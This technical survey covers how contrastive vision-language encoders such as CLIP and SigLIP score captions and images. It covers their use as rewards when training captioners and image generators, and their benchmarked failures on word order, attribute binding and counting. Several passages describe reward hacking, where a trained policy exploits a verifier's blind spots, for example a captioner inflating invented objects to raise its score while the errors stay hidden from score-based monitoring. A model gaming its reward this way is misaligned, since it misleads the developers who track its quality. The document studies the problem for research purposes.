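# Errors of contrastive vision-language verifiers and of the models trained against them

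## How a contrastive encoder scores images and captions, and how the score trains a model

A contrastive vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training brings the lists for a matching image and caption close together, so the closeness of two lists can be used to score how well a caption fits an image. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the best-known encoder of this kind. Google's SigLIP is a later variant with a different training loss.

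Engineers first used these encoders to search and classify images, and now also use their scores to train other models. A model that writes captions or generates images makes several attempts, the encoder scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. An encoder used this way is a *verifier*, as is any model or program whose score on an output serves as the reward in training. The model being trained is the *policy*.

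The encoders make well-known mistakes about word order, number, negation and which attribute belongs to which object. How those mistakes affect a policy trained against the score is much less clear. They might do little harm, because the score is right often enough. The policy might learn to exploit them. Or the policy might keep making errors that don't lower the score, and nobody notices because people also use the score to monitor the policy. Which outcome to expect depends a good deal on how the score is computed and how training uses it.

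### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They first tried a model that predicted the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted the words without their order learned to recognise object classes three times faster. Training the model only to match whole captions with images was another four times more efficient. They chose this task for CLIP because it is an easier substitute for describing an image.

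Each training step uses a random batch of N image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector $v_i$, the text encoder turns each caption into a vector $t_i$, and both vectors are rescaled to length one. The product $v_i \cdot t_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for image i and caption j, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Of the N × N cosines in a batch, N come from real pairs and the rest from mismatched pairs, called negatives. CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs gives just over a billion negatives per step.

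The loss rewards high cosines for real pairs and low ones for negatives, in both directions. In the form that *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right)$$

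The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The temperature τ, which is learned during training, controls how much a small difference in cosine affects these probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100.

SigLIP replaces this contest with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image-caption pair, though the negatives still come from the batch. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, write its loss as the average over images of $-\sum_j \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\, v_i\cdot t_j + b)\big)$. Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ and b are learned constants. The formula multiplies by τ, whereas CLIP's divides by it.

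Neither loss does much to make the encoder learn grammar. In an invented example, a small batch includes a photo of a dog chasing a cat and has three captions. The correct caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the photo, one about a horse in a field has 0.20, and one about a bowl of soup has 0.15. With 1/τ at 100, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.99995 and the image-to-text loss is about 0.00005. The encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this photo, whether or not it distinguishes who is chasing whom. If "a cat chasing a dog" is added to the batch, an encoder that ignores word order gives it 0.30 as well, so the probability of the correct caption falls to one half and the loss rises to 0.69. This larger loss pushes the encoder strongly to learn word order, but it arises only if the swapped caption is in the batch.

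*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Concrete Jungle* (2026) both point out that random draws rarely supply *hard negatives*, meaning wrong captions that share most of their content with the right one. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) explains that CLIP needs huge batches because the batch is its only source of negatives. Bigger batches help only so much, because even a billion mismatched pairs consist overwhelmingly of unrelated images and captions, such as a photo of a dog and a caption about soup.

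Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets and asked several models to match captions to images. Most models lost only a little accuracy, which is direct evidence that the matching task can be done without grammar. Pham and colleagues add a cause in the architecture. Each encoder compresses its whole input into a single vector, and they argue that this final pooling mixes up the nouns and adjectives from different parts of the image or sentence. Whichever cause matters more, the encoders tend to treat a caption as a bag of words.

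### The CLIP-S score

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a measure of caption quality, CLIP-S:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(v,t) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v,t),\,0)$$

Suppose a photo and the caption "a dog on a beach" have a cosine of 0.31. The score is 2.5 × 0.31 = 0.775. A vaguer caption, "an animal outdoors", with a cosine of 0.26, scores 0.65. A negative cosine, such as −0.05, would score 0, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. Their cosines ranged from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1 and doesn't change which of two captions scores higher.

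Because the scores fall in a narrow range, those of a correct caption and one that is badly wrong in one detail may differ by only a hundredth or two. Training with the score as a reward therefore depends on differences of that size.

### From score to reward

In the basic training loop, the policy produces several outputs for the same input, and the verifier scores each one. An update to the policy's weights then makes the outputs that scored well more probable and the others less probable.

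To judge whether a caption scored well, training needs another score to compare it with. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes an early captioner that trained on CLIP-S and used its own output for this comparison. It wrote one caption by always choosing the most likely next word and another by a wider search. The update was proportional to the difference between their scores. If the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.78, the update made the second caption more likely, with a weight of 0.08.

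Most recent work uses a larger group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text models, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and image researchers have since taken it over. For a group of G outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *group-relative advantage* of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

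A positive advantage raises the probability of that output and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm limits how much any one update can change a probability.

Four captions with CLIP-S of 0.80, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four captions with 0.755, 0.750, 0.750 and 0.745 get the same advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale, including the factor of 2.5 in CLIP-S. So a difference that may be pure noise can change the policy as much as a real one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this illusory advantage. But *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) points out that the software for Flow-GRPO, a widely used version of GRPO for image generators, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, so a group whose images all score nearly alike gets small advantages, as it should.

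Under either version, only score differences within a group affect training, so a verifier that scores every output for a given input 0.2 too high does no harm. When all the outputs in a group get the same score, the group provides no training signal.

### The KL penalty

Left alone, this loop would chase the score wherever it leads. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. As *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) puts it for image generators, training maximises

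$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference model})$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference, and its value varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (2025) set it to one millionth, which almost removes the penalty.

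Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. When the reward came from an object detector that checks counts, colours and positions, both versions reached 95% on that check. But a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, a model of human taste, image quality held up even without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality measures missed any damage in this case because they overlap with PickScore.

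The KL penalty increases with the policy's distance from the starting model, whether the policy has corrected a mistake or picked up a new one. It therefore slows exploitation but also helps preserve the starting model's own errors.

### Two other routes

GRPO uses only the score that the verifier returns. An encoder like CLIP is also differentiable, so one can compute how to change each pixel to raise the score, then pass this gradient back through the image generator to update its weights. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists ReFL and DRaFT as methods of this type. It also cites an earlier suspicion that such methods lead to more exploitation, because the gradient gives the policy the exact direction in which the score rises. This doesn't work as directly for captions, because words are discrete choices with no values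 in between.

The other method uses preference pairs. The verifier or a person picks the better of two outputs, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. The basic version uses only the order of the two scores, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 0.1.

### Many captions for one image, or many images for one prompt

"Training against CLIP" can refer to either of two set-ups, and a given weakness of the encoder has different effects in each.

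A captioner gets one image and writes many captions. The image vector v stays fixed, so the caption whose vector $t_i$ lies closest to v scores highest. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), for example, the policy writes eight captions per image, though a language model with a checklist scores them instead of CLIP. CLIP can score two captions differently only if its text encoder gives them different vectors. If it gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same vector, the two captions get the same reward, whatever the photo shows.

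An image generator draws many images for each prompt (Lee and colleagues used groups of 16). The text vector t is the same for the whole group, so the scores differ only because the image vectors do. If the text encoder gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same vector, any given picture gets the same score under both prompts. Training then pushes the generator toward the same pictures for both prompts, and the pictures for one of them will tend to be wrong, because the reward contains no information that distinguishes the two.

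How much word-order errors matter depends on the prompts. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis, 2026) used CLIP similarity as part of the reward, with prompts that combined "a photo of" with the name of one object class. Word-order errors can't arise with these prompts because each one names only a single object class.

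Some designs mix the two. In *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, a multimodal language model describes a picture, an image decoder redraws it from the description, and CLIP compares the original with the copy. That score doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so only the image encoder's weaknesses affect it.

### Why developers choose a small encoder

The main attraction of CLIP-S as a reward for captioners is that it needs only the image, not reference captions written by people. The older standard reward, CIDEr, compares the policy's caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. This limits training to images with such captions and favours captions that mention only the obvious objects, as people's captions mostly do. In tests by Hessel and colleagues, CLIP-S also agreed with human raters better than the reference-based measures did. On one set of expert ratings, its rank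 correlation was 51.2 (where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, which uses human references.

Contrastive encoders also score pairs quickly. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues used one with an 86-million-parameter image encoder to score about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, or about 15 milliseconds a pair. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports 89 milliseconds per image for HPSv3, a much larger reward model, on far newer hardware.

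For image generators, a small encoder's speed matters little, because generating an image takes much longer than scoring it, even with a large model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives 1.75 seconds to generate one image and 0.04 seconds more to score it with a large vision-language model, so a verifier that took no time would save about 2%. Small encoders still have the advantage that they use little memory and provide a usable gradient. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) notes that the larger models often produce their verdict as text, which makes it impractical to pass gradients back through them.

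Many reward models without "CLIP" in their names are built on it. According to Hong and colleagues, PickScore and HPSv2 (the Human Preference Score) are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images, and Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP's image vectors. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a different vision-language model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* argues that the encoder limits how good the CLIP-based models can be, and describes a shift toward larger vision-language models as the basis for rewards. So CLIP is no longer the state of the art as a verifier, but much of the evidence on trained policies comes from CLIP and models built on it.

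### Kinds of error

A verifier can make several kinds of error, and for training, the kind matters more than the overall error rate. We measure errors against the *true score*, the quality of an output according to a check that doesn't involve the verifier, such as human labels or a known answer. All the examples below are invented.

A *random error* has no pattern. For example, the encoder might score "a man on a scooter" slightly above "a man on a bicycle" for one photo of a cyclist, then score the next fifty photos of cyclists correctly. Such errors largely cancel out over many training updates.

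A *blind spot* is a recognisable class of outputs that the verifier scores wrongly. For example, the encoder might be unreliable on every caption that mentions more than four of any object. These errors don't cancel, because the same mistake recurs whenever the policy produces that kind of output.

A verifier's blind spots come in two forms. One is *indifference*, where the verifier gives right and wrong outputs the same score. For a photo of a red cup on a blue plate, it gives both "a red cup on a blue plate" and "a blue cup on a red plate" 0.78. The other is a *wrong preference*, where it scores the wrong output higher. For a photo of three boats, it gives "three boats" 0.71 and "a busy harbour full of boats" 0.77. A wrong output that the verifier rewards, like this second caption, is a *false positive*.

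Real verifiers show both forms. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb, and the other had none. They counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave identical scores in 143 pairs. HPS never tied, but it chose the clean image 108 times and the defective one 94 times, which is close to chance. When scores have many decimal places, indifference appears as differences that carry no information about the defect, rather than as exact ties. Aesthetic Score chose the defective image 118 times, which looks more like a mild wrong preference. The *selection error* summarizes such counts in a single number. It is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs, with ties counting one half. It is 0.42 for Grounding DINO, 0.47 for HPS and 0.58 for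 Aesthetic Score. This number doesn't separate ties from wrong choices, and most of Grounding DINO's error comes from ties.

The remaining terms describe the policy after training. An *inherited error* is one that the policy had before training, or shares with the verifier, and that remains after training because the verifier doesn't penalise it. For example, a captioner might confuse left and right in 12% of the captions where the difference matters, and still do so at the same rate after a week of training against an encoder that gives both versions the same score.

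An *exploited error* becomes more frequent because the verifier rewards it. Before training, the same captioner mentioned objects that aren't in the photo in 2% of its captions. The encoder scores a caption slightly higher for each plausible object mentioned, so after training the captioner makes this error in 30% of its captions.

A *hidden error* is one that doesn't show in any measurement made with the verifier. The developer of this captioner tracks average CLIP-S, sees it rise from 0.74 to 0.82, and concludes that the captions have improved. The left-right confusion and the imaginary objects are both hidden from the developer, and the imaginary objects helped raise the average. But anyone who reads a few dozen captions next to their photos will probably notice the imaginary objects, because there are now so many of them. The left-right errors are no more common than before, so a reader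 has to check for them specifically.

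## Errors on word order and attribute binding

The captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Telling them apart requires linking each colour to the right object, which researchers call *attribute binding*. A verifier that treats the caption as a bag of words only checks for red, blue, a cube and a sphere, and finds them in both pictures.

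Tests since 2022 have shown that contrastive encoders come close to behaving this way. Newer encoders do better on pictures with two coloured objects, but with three objects they still score barely above chance.

### Two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test of 400 examples that experts put together by hand. Each example has two photos and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, one photo shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants and the other shows plants surrounding a lightbulb.

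Write $s(C, I)$ for the encoder's score for caption C and image I, where $C_0$ belongs with $I_0$ and $C_1$ with $I_1$. An example counts towards the *text score* if the encoder picks the right caption for both images:

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_1,I_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)$$

It counts towards the *image score* if the encoder picks the right image for both captions:

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_0,I_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0)$$

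The text score compares captions for a fixed image, as in training a captioner, and the image score compares images for a fixed caption, as in training an image generator. The group score requires all four comparisons to be correct. Random guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores and 16.7% on the group score.

CLIP (the small ViT-B/32 version) got a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 8%. Crowdworkers got 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%.

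The image score is well below chance, which happens when the encoder tends to pick the same photo for both captions. If the two caption vectors are almost identical, whichever photo is closer to one is also closer to the other. The encoder is then right for one caption and wrong for the other, so its selection error is 0.5, but it fails the example.

This is a problem for training an image generator, because the verifier can reward the same picture for two prompts with opposite meanings. The 10.5% doesn't predict what happens in training, though, because Winoground's photos often differ in much more than the arrangement of the objects, and those differences can decide which photo scores higher. The images a generator makes for a single prompt probably look more alike.

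CLIP's text score was 81% on the 26 examples where the reordering changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", slightly above the crowdworkers' 77%. It was 35% when the captions only swapped objects and 23% when they swapped relations (verbs, adjectives or prepositions). So CLIP has trouble mainly when the captions differ only in structure and the words keep their meanings.

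### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

Winoground is small, and some of its examples need common sense as well as grammar. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a much larger benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Each case has one picture and a choice of captions, so ARO has no equivalent of Winoground's image score.

The relation part has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution part has 28,748, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 63% on relation and 62% on attribution, where guessing gives 50%. In the order part, the encoder has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it, so guessing gives 20%. CLIP scored 46% on captions from COCO and 59% on those from Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned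 photos.

Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd, which is a serious flaw because a model can often reject them without the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar, on ARO and two similar benchmarks. On 9 of the 10 tasks, one of these models beat all 17 CLIP-type encoders tested. On ARO's attribution part, the plausibility model scored 83% and the best encoder 63%. On the COCO order part, the grammar model scored 74% and the best encoder 45%.

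A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model handles word order or attribute binding, because it can get that score by learning what sensible captions look like. CLIP scored only about 62% on attribution even though it could have used the same clues, so the flaw in the test makes its result look worse, if anything. The flaw does cast doubt on the gains of encoders retrained on swapped captions, which improved much more on the older tests than on the replacement that Hsieh and colleagues built.

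That replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT rewrote COCO captions into fluent but wrong ones, and people removed any that fit the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then kept a subset in which plausibility and grammar favour the wrong caption as often as the right one. Both blind models fall to about 50% on it, which is chance. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the small CLIP, for the largest encoder they tested (ViT-bigG, with 17 times as many parameters) and for people.

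| Change that makes the caption wrong | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-bigG | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 90.9 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Replace an attribute | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replace a relation | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Add an object | 77.2 | 92.2 | 99 |
| Add an attribute | 68.8 | 84.5 | 99 |
| Swap two attributes | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Swap two objects | 61.4 | 62.2 | 99 |

CLIP does worst on the two swaps, the only changes that keep the same set of words, as one would expect if it reads a caption as a bag of words. The larger encoder is clearly better on swapped attributes. It shows no real gain on swapped objects, though that row has only 246 cases, so a difference of a few points could be noise. A captioner trained against such a score will usually lose reward for calling a cat a dog. But if it mixes up which of two people is wearing the red shirt, the score will favour the correct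 caption only about two times in three.

Hsieh and colleagues reran CLIP ViT-B/32 on the relation part of ARO and got 51%, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 63%. Most of the gap probably comes from how the scores were averaged. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 cases, and CLIP is right on 49% of those, which is no better than guessing. An average over cases therefore comes out near 50%, while an average over relations gives "to the left of" no more weight than "eating".

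### Newer encoders

Those results date from 2022 and 2023. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested 20 encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, including Google's SigLIP 2. They made the test pictures with an image generator, drawing on 250 kinds of object, 20 colours and four spatial relations, and used other models to remove pictures that didn't match their captions. People agreed with this filter at least 94% of the time.

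In the *Swap* test, the encoder chooses between the correct caption and every version with the colours reassigned, which gives two captions for two objects and six for three. When the test is about position, the captions swap the objects' positions instead. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for objects on a plain white background.

| Encoder | Colours, two objects | Colours, three objects | Positions, two objects |
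|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenCLIP) | 55.2 | 15.5 | 54.3 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (OpenCLIP) | 70.6 | 15.9 | 58.2 |
| SigLIP Large | 73.5 | 16.2 | 57.9 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 73.0 | 17.4 | 57.4 |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0 | 18.8 | 57.4 |
| People | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |

With two coloured objects, the newer encoders are clearly better than the small CLIP, and the selection error falls from 0.45 to 0.26. But SigLIP 2 is hardly better than SigLIP, and the Giant version is hardly better than the Base version. With three objects, all of them perform close to chance. SigLIP 2 Giant picks the right colour out of 20 for a single object 92% of the time, so colour recognition isn't the problem. Sbrolli and colleagues suggest that the encoders have learned a rule of thumb for two objects that doesn't extend to three.

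A blind test supports these numbers. A language model that saw only the captions scored 51% on the two-object Swap test, so, unlike in ARO, the wording doesn't reveal the correct answer.

The second test, *Confusion*, separates swapped attributes from other binding errors by adding captions that repeat an object or a colour. For the picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the wrong captions include "a red cube and a red sphere" and "a red cube and a blue cube". With two coloured objects there are 16 captions to choose from, so guessing gives 6.3%. SigLIP 2 Giant got 54%. Some drop from 74% is inevitable when an imperfect model has to rank the correct caption above 15 wrong ones instead of one, but Sbrolli and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of a deeper weakness.

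Of the SigLIP models' mistakes with two objects, 51% swapped the colours, 28% repeated an object in two colours ("a red cube and a blue cube"), 12% gave both objects the same colour, and 9% repeated both the object and the colour. For the CLIP models, the shares were 45%, 27%, 18% and 11%. Swapped colours are the most common mistake even though only a few of the 15 wrong captions contain them.

Bag-of-words behaviour doesn't explain the other errors. "A red cube and a blue cube" omits the sphere, so a verifier that only checked for words should score it lower than the full caption. When it scores higher, the encoder has a wrong preference, and a captioner could learn to omit the sphere. If the SigLIP breakdown also holds for SigLIP 2 Giant, a caption that repeats an object or colour scores highest for roughly a fifth of the pictures.

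Taken literally, the test's recipe for wrong captions would also produce "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true of the picture. But people scored 97.5% on the two-object colour version, so the final test can't contain many true captions marked as wrong.

Realistic backgrounds can make colour errors more common and position errors less common. Sbrolli and colleagues compared pictures of the same objects on white and in a full scene, with a more natural caption for the scene. In the full scene, SigLIP 2 Giant's accuracy fell from 72% to 69% on swapped colours and from 52% to 42% on the Confusion test, but rose from 61% to 75% on swapped positions. They attribute the drops to distracting colours in the scene and the rise to its cues about layout. A developer who tests a verifier only on pictures with white backgrounds would underestimate its colour errors and overestimate its position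 errors.

Whether SigLIP beats CLIP depends on the test. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025), SigLIP scored 48% on the attribution part of ARO, against 61% for CLIP ViT-B/32. On a test with simple computer-drawn shapes, where guessing gives 25%, SigLIP scored 13% and CLIP 22%. A score as far below chance as 13% means the encoder systematically favours wrong captions. So a good average on one binding test doesn't show that an encoder is safe to use as a reward on different pictures.

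### Why contrastive training leaves the errors in place

The oldest explanation for these errors is that encoders can match captions with images in random batches without using word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled all the words in COCO's captions, CLIP's rate of ranking a correct caption first fell by about a third, from 50% to 34%, which is still far above chance with 5,000 images. This evidence is a bit weaker for CLIP than for the other models in the experiment. CLIP makes some use of word order, or at least does worse on text that doesn't read like a caption.

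Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) put the argument in mathematical form in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. They prove that, given a pair of encoders that fully meets the contrastive objective, there is another text encoder that meets it equally well but gives a caption and its swapped version the same vector. The objective therefore doesn't favour the text encoder that respects word order. The proof doesn't show that training tends to find the other one, and the evidence for that comes from the test results above.

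Kang and colleagues make the much stronger claim that no amount of training could fix these errors, because they come from comparing single vectors by cosine. Their argument starts from what CLIP does well. The vector for a picture of a cube and a sphere should be close to the vectors for "cube" and "sphere" and far from those for everything else. If the vectors of all concepts sum to roughly zero, the best choice for the picture's vector is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, rescaled to length one.

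Next, a picture of a red cube should stay close to a picture of a plain cube, with a small shift towards the word "red". Write $c$ and $s$ for the plain cube and sphere, and $r$ and $b$ for the words "red" and "blue". Then

$$\text{red cube} = (1-\delta)\,c + p\,r, \qquad \text{blue sphere} = (1-\delta)\,s + q\,b$$

where δ is small, and p and q set the size of the shifts. Adding the two, and leaving out the rescaling, gives the picture with both objects:

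$$(1-\delta)(c+s) + p\,r + q\,b$$

For a blue cube and a red sphere, the parts are $(1-\delta)c + q\,b$ and $(1-\delta)s + p\,r$, and their sum is the same as for a red cube and a blue sphere. The sum therefore doesn't determine which colour belongs to which object. If the two pictures have the same vector, every caption scores the same on both.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that "red" shifts a cube and a sphere in the same direction by the same amount. Kang and colleagues allow for random deviations from this, but an encoder could learn a systematic one, such as a direction that represents red cubes in particular. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many such directions, though not for every combination of object and attribute. The derivation gives a good reason why binding is hard for this type of encoder, but finding out whether it is impossible requires examining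 the vectors of real encoders.

### What the vectors contain

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on synthetic scenes with two objects, such as coloured shapes or animals. They first confirmed the usual attribute-binding failure. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, it was right between 50% and 58% of the time, depending on the dataset.

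Then they trained *linear probes* on the image vectors and the text vectors separately, one for each kind of object. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here predicts the object's colour from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They tested the probes on combinations of object and colour that hadn't appeared in the probes' training. On the coloured shapes, with eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time on image vectors and 100% on text vectors.

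A baseline of 50% is fairer than the roughly 12% expected from guessing among eight colours, because a pure bag of words would still list the two colours in the scene, and picking one at random would be right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise the colours without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Compared with these figures, the image result is still strong evidence that CLIP's vectors encode which colour belongs to which object, but the text result is less decisive.

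A second experiment on images supports the first. Each image showed many green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. The red sphere hardly changes a bag-of-words description of the scene, which already includes red things and spheres. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. The ordinary method, comparing the image with captions, did no better than chance.

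CLIP acts as a bag of words when it compares an image with a caption, even though the image vector and the text vector each encode which attribute belongs to which object. The two encoders store this binding in different directions, so the cosine between the vectors doesn't reflect it.

An invented example with three-number vectors shows how this can happen. The first number represents the content that both encoders express in the same way: red, blue, a cube and a sphere. The image encoder uses the second number to store which colour goes with which object, and the text encoder uses the third number to store the same information.

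| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of a red cube and a blue sphere | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Picture of a blue cube and a red sphere | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| "a red cube and a blue sphere" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| "a blue cube and a red sphere" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

All four vectors have length one. A probe can distinguish the two pictures by the sign of the second number, and the two captions by the sign of the third. But the cosine of either picture with either caption is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because each binding number is multiplied by zero. Suppose a fixed matrix moves the third number of each caption to the second position. The first picture then has a cosine of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 with its own caption and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with the swapped one.

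Koishigarina and colleagues left the real CLIP encoder unchanged and trained a single matrix to apply to its text vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as negatives. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with CLIP's 428 million. Accuracy on new combinations rose to between 94% and 97% on the three synthetic datasets. This contradicts the claim by Kang and colleagues that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't restore binding. If a picture and its swapped version had the same vector, no matrix could separate them. The proof by Kang and colleagues applies to an idealised encoder, and the real one evidently keeps some binding information that the idealised one would lose.

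The gain is smaller on photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO captions, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74%, still far below the roughly 99% that people reach. Recognition of single objects also got slightly worse, which is consistent with the idea that binding competes with other content for space in the vector. It is well established that CLIP stores binding in simple scenes, but less clear how much it stores for a crowded photo. Even on coloured shapes, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes.

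A plain cosine reward gives the policy little of the information about word order and attribute binding. Scores are still rarely tied exactly, and GRPO can turn even a tiny difference within a group into large advantages. If the encoder scores the correct caption above its swapped version about half the time, the update pushes the captioner in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one.

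A reward may avoid part of the problem if it compares the original picture with one that a decoder draws from the policy's description. In the invented example, the two pictures have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so a description that swapped the colours would lose a lot of reward. It is harder to say how much it would lose with a real encoder. High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the loss would be large, because a probe can detect a difference between two vectors that is too small to change the cosine much.

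## Errors on counting and negation

Contrastive encoders handle number and negation badly because number words and "no" have little influence on the score compared with the nouns around them. Swapping two words in a caption also barely changes the score, but that is less surprising because the caption keeps the same set of words. Number and negation should be easier, since "three dogs" and "five dogs" contain different words, and so do "a dog" and "no dog".

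### How well encoders count

The standard test of counting is CountBench, introduced in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023). It has 540 captioned images from the web, 60 for each number from two to ten. The encoder scores the original caption and eight copies, each with a different number, so random guessing is right 11% of the time. The small CLIP (ViT-B/32) picked the right number 32% of the time. *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication, got 27.5%.

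CLIP can roughly estimate quantity. Its wrong counts were off by a little over two on average, while random wrong answers would be off by more than three. A reward based on this score would probably penalize a captioner for writing "nine dogs" under a photo of three, but it would barely distinguish "six" from "five".

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) tests the same ability with pairs of captions, such as "There are four zebras" and "There are six zebras", so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62%. It did no better when both numbers were three or less, perhaps because the wrong number is then always close to the right one. In a third version, the true number is at least four and the wrong one at most three. An encoder biased towards the most common number words would score below 50% there, but CLIP scored 58%. The plurality test only requires distinguishing one object from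 several, as in "exactly one flower" against "some flowers". CLIP scored 56%, a selection error of 0.44.

In the most recent measurements, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cut the CountBench captions down to a number and a noun, such as "3 light bulbs", and tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Accuracy rose from 43% for the smallest encoder to 64% for a mid-sized one, but was about 60% for the two largest. These figures probably overstate how well the encoders count. CountBench took its images from LAION, the public collection of web images on which OpenCLIP trained, so the encoders may have seen many of them with their original captions. Some numbers are also easy to guess without counting. For example, one caption is about the seven statues at Ahu Akivi on Easter Island, and an encoder that recognises the place may know the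 number.

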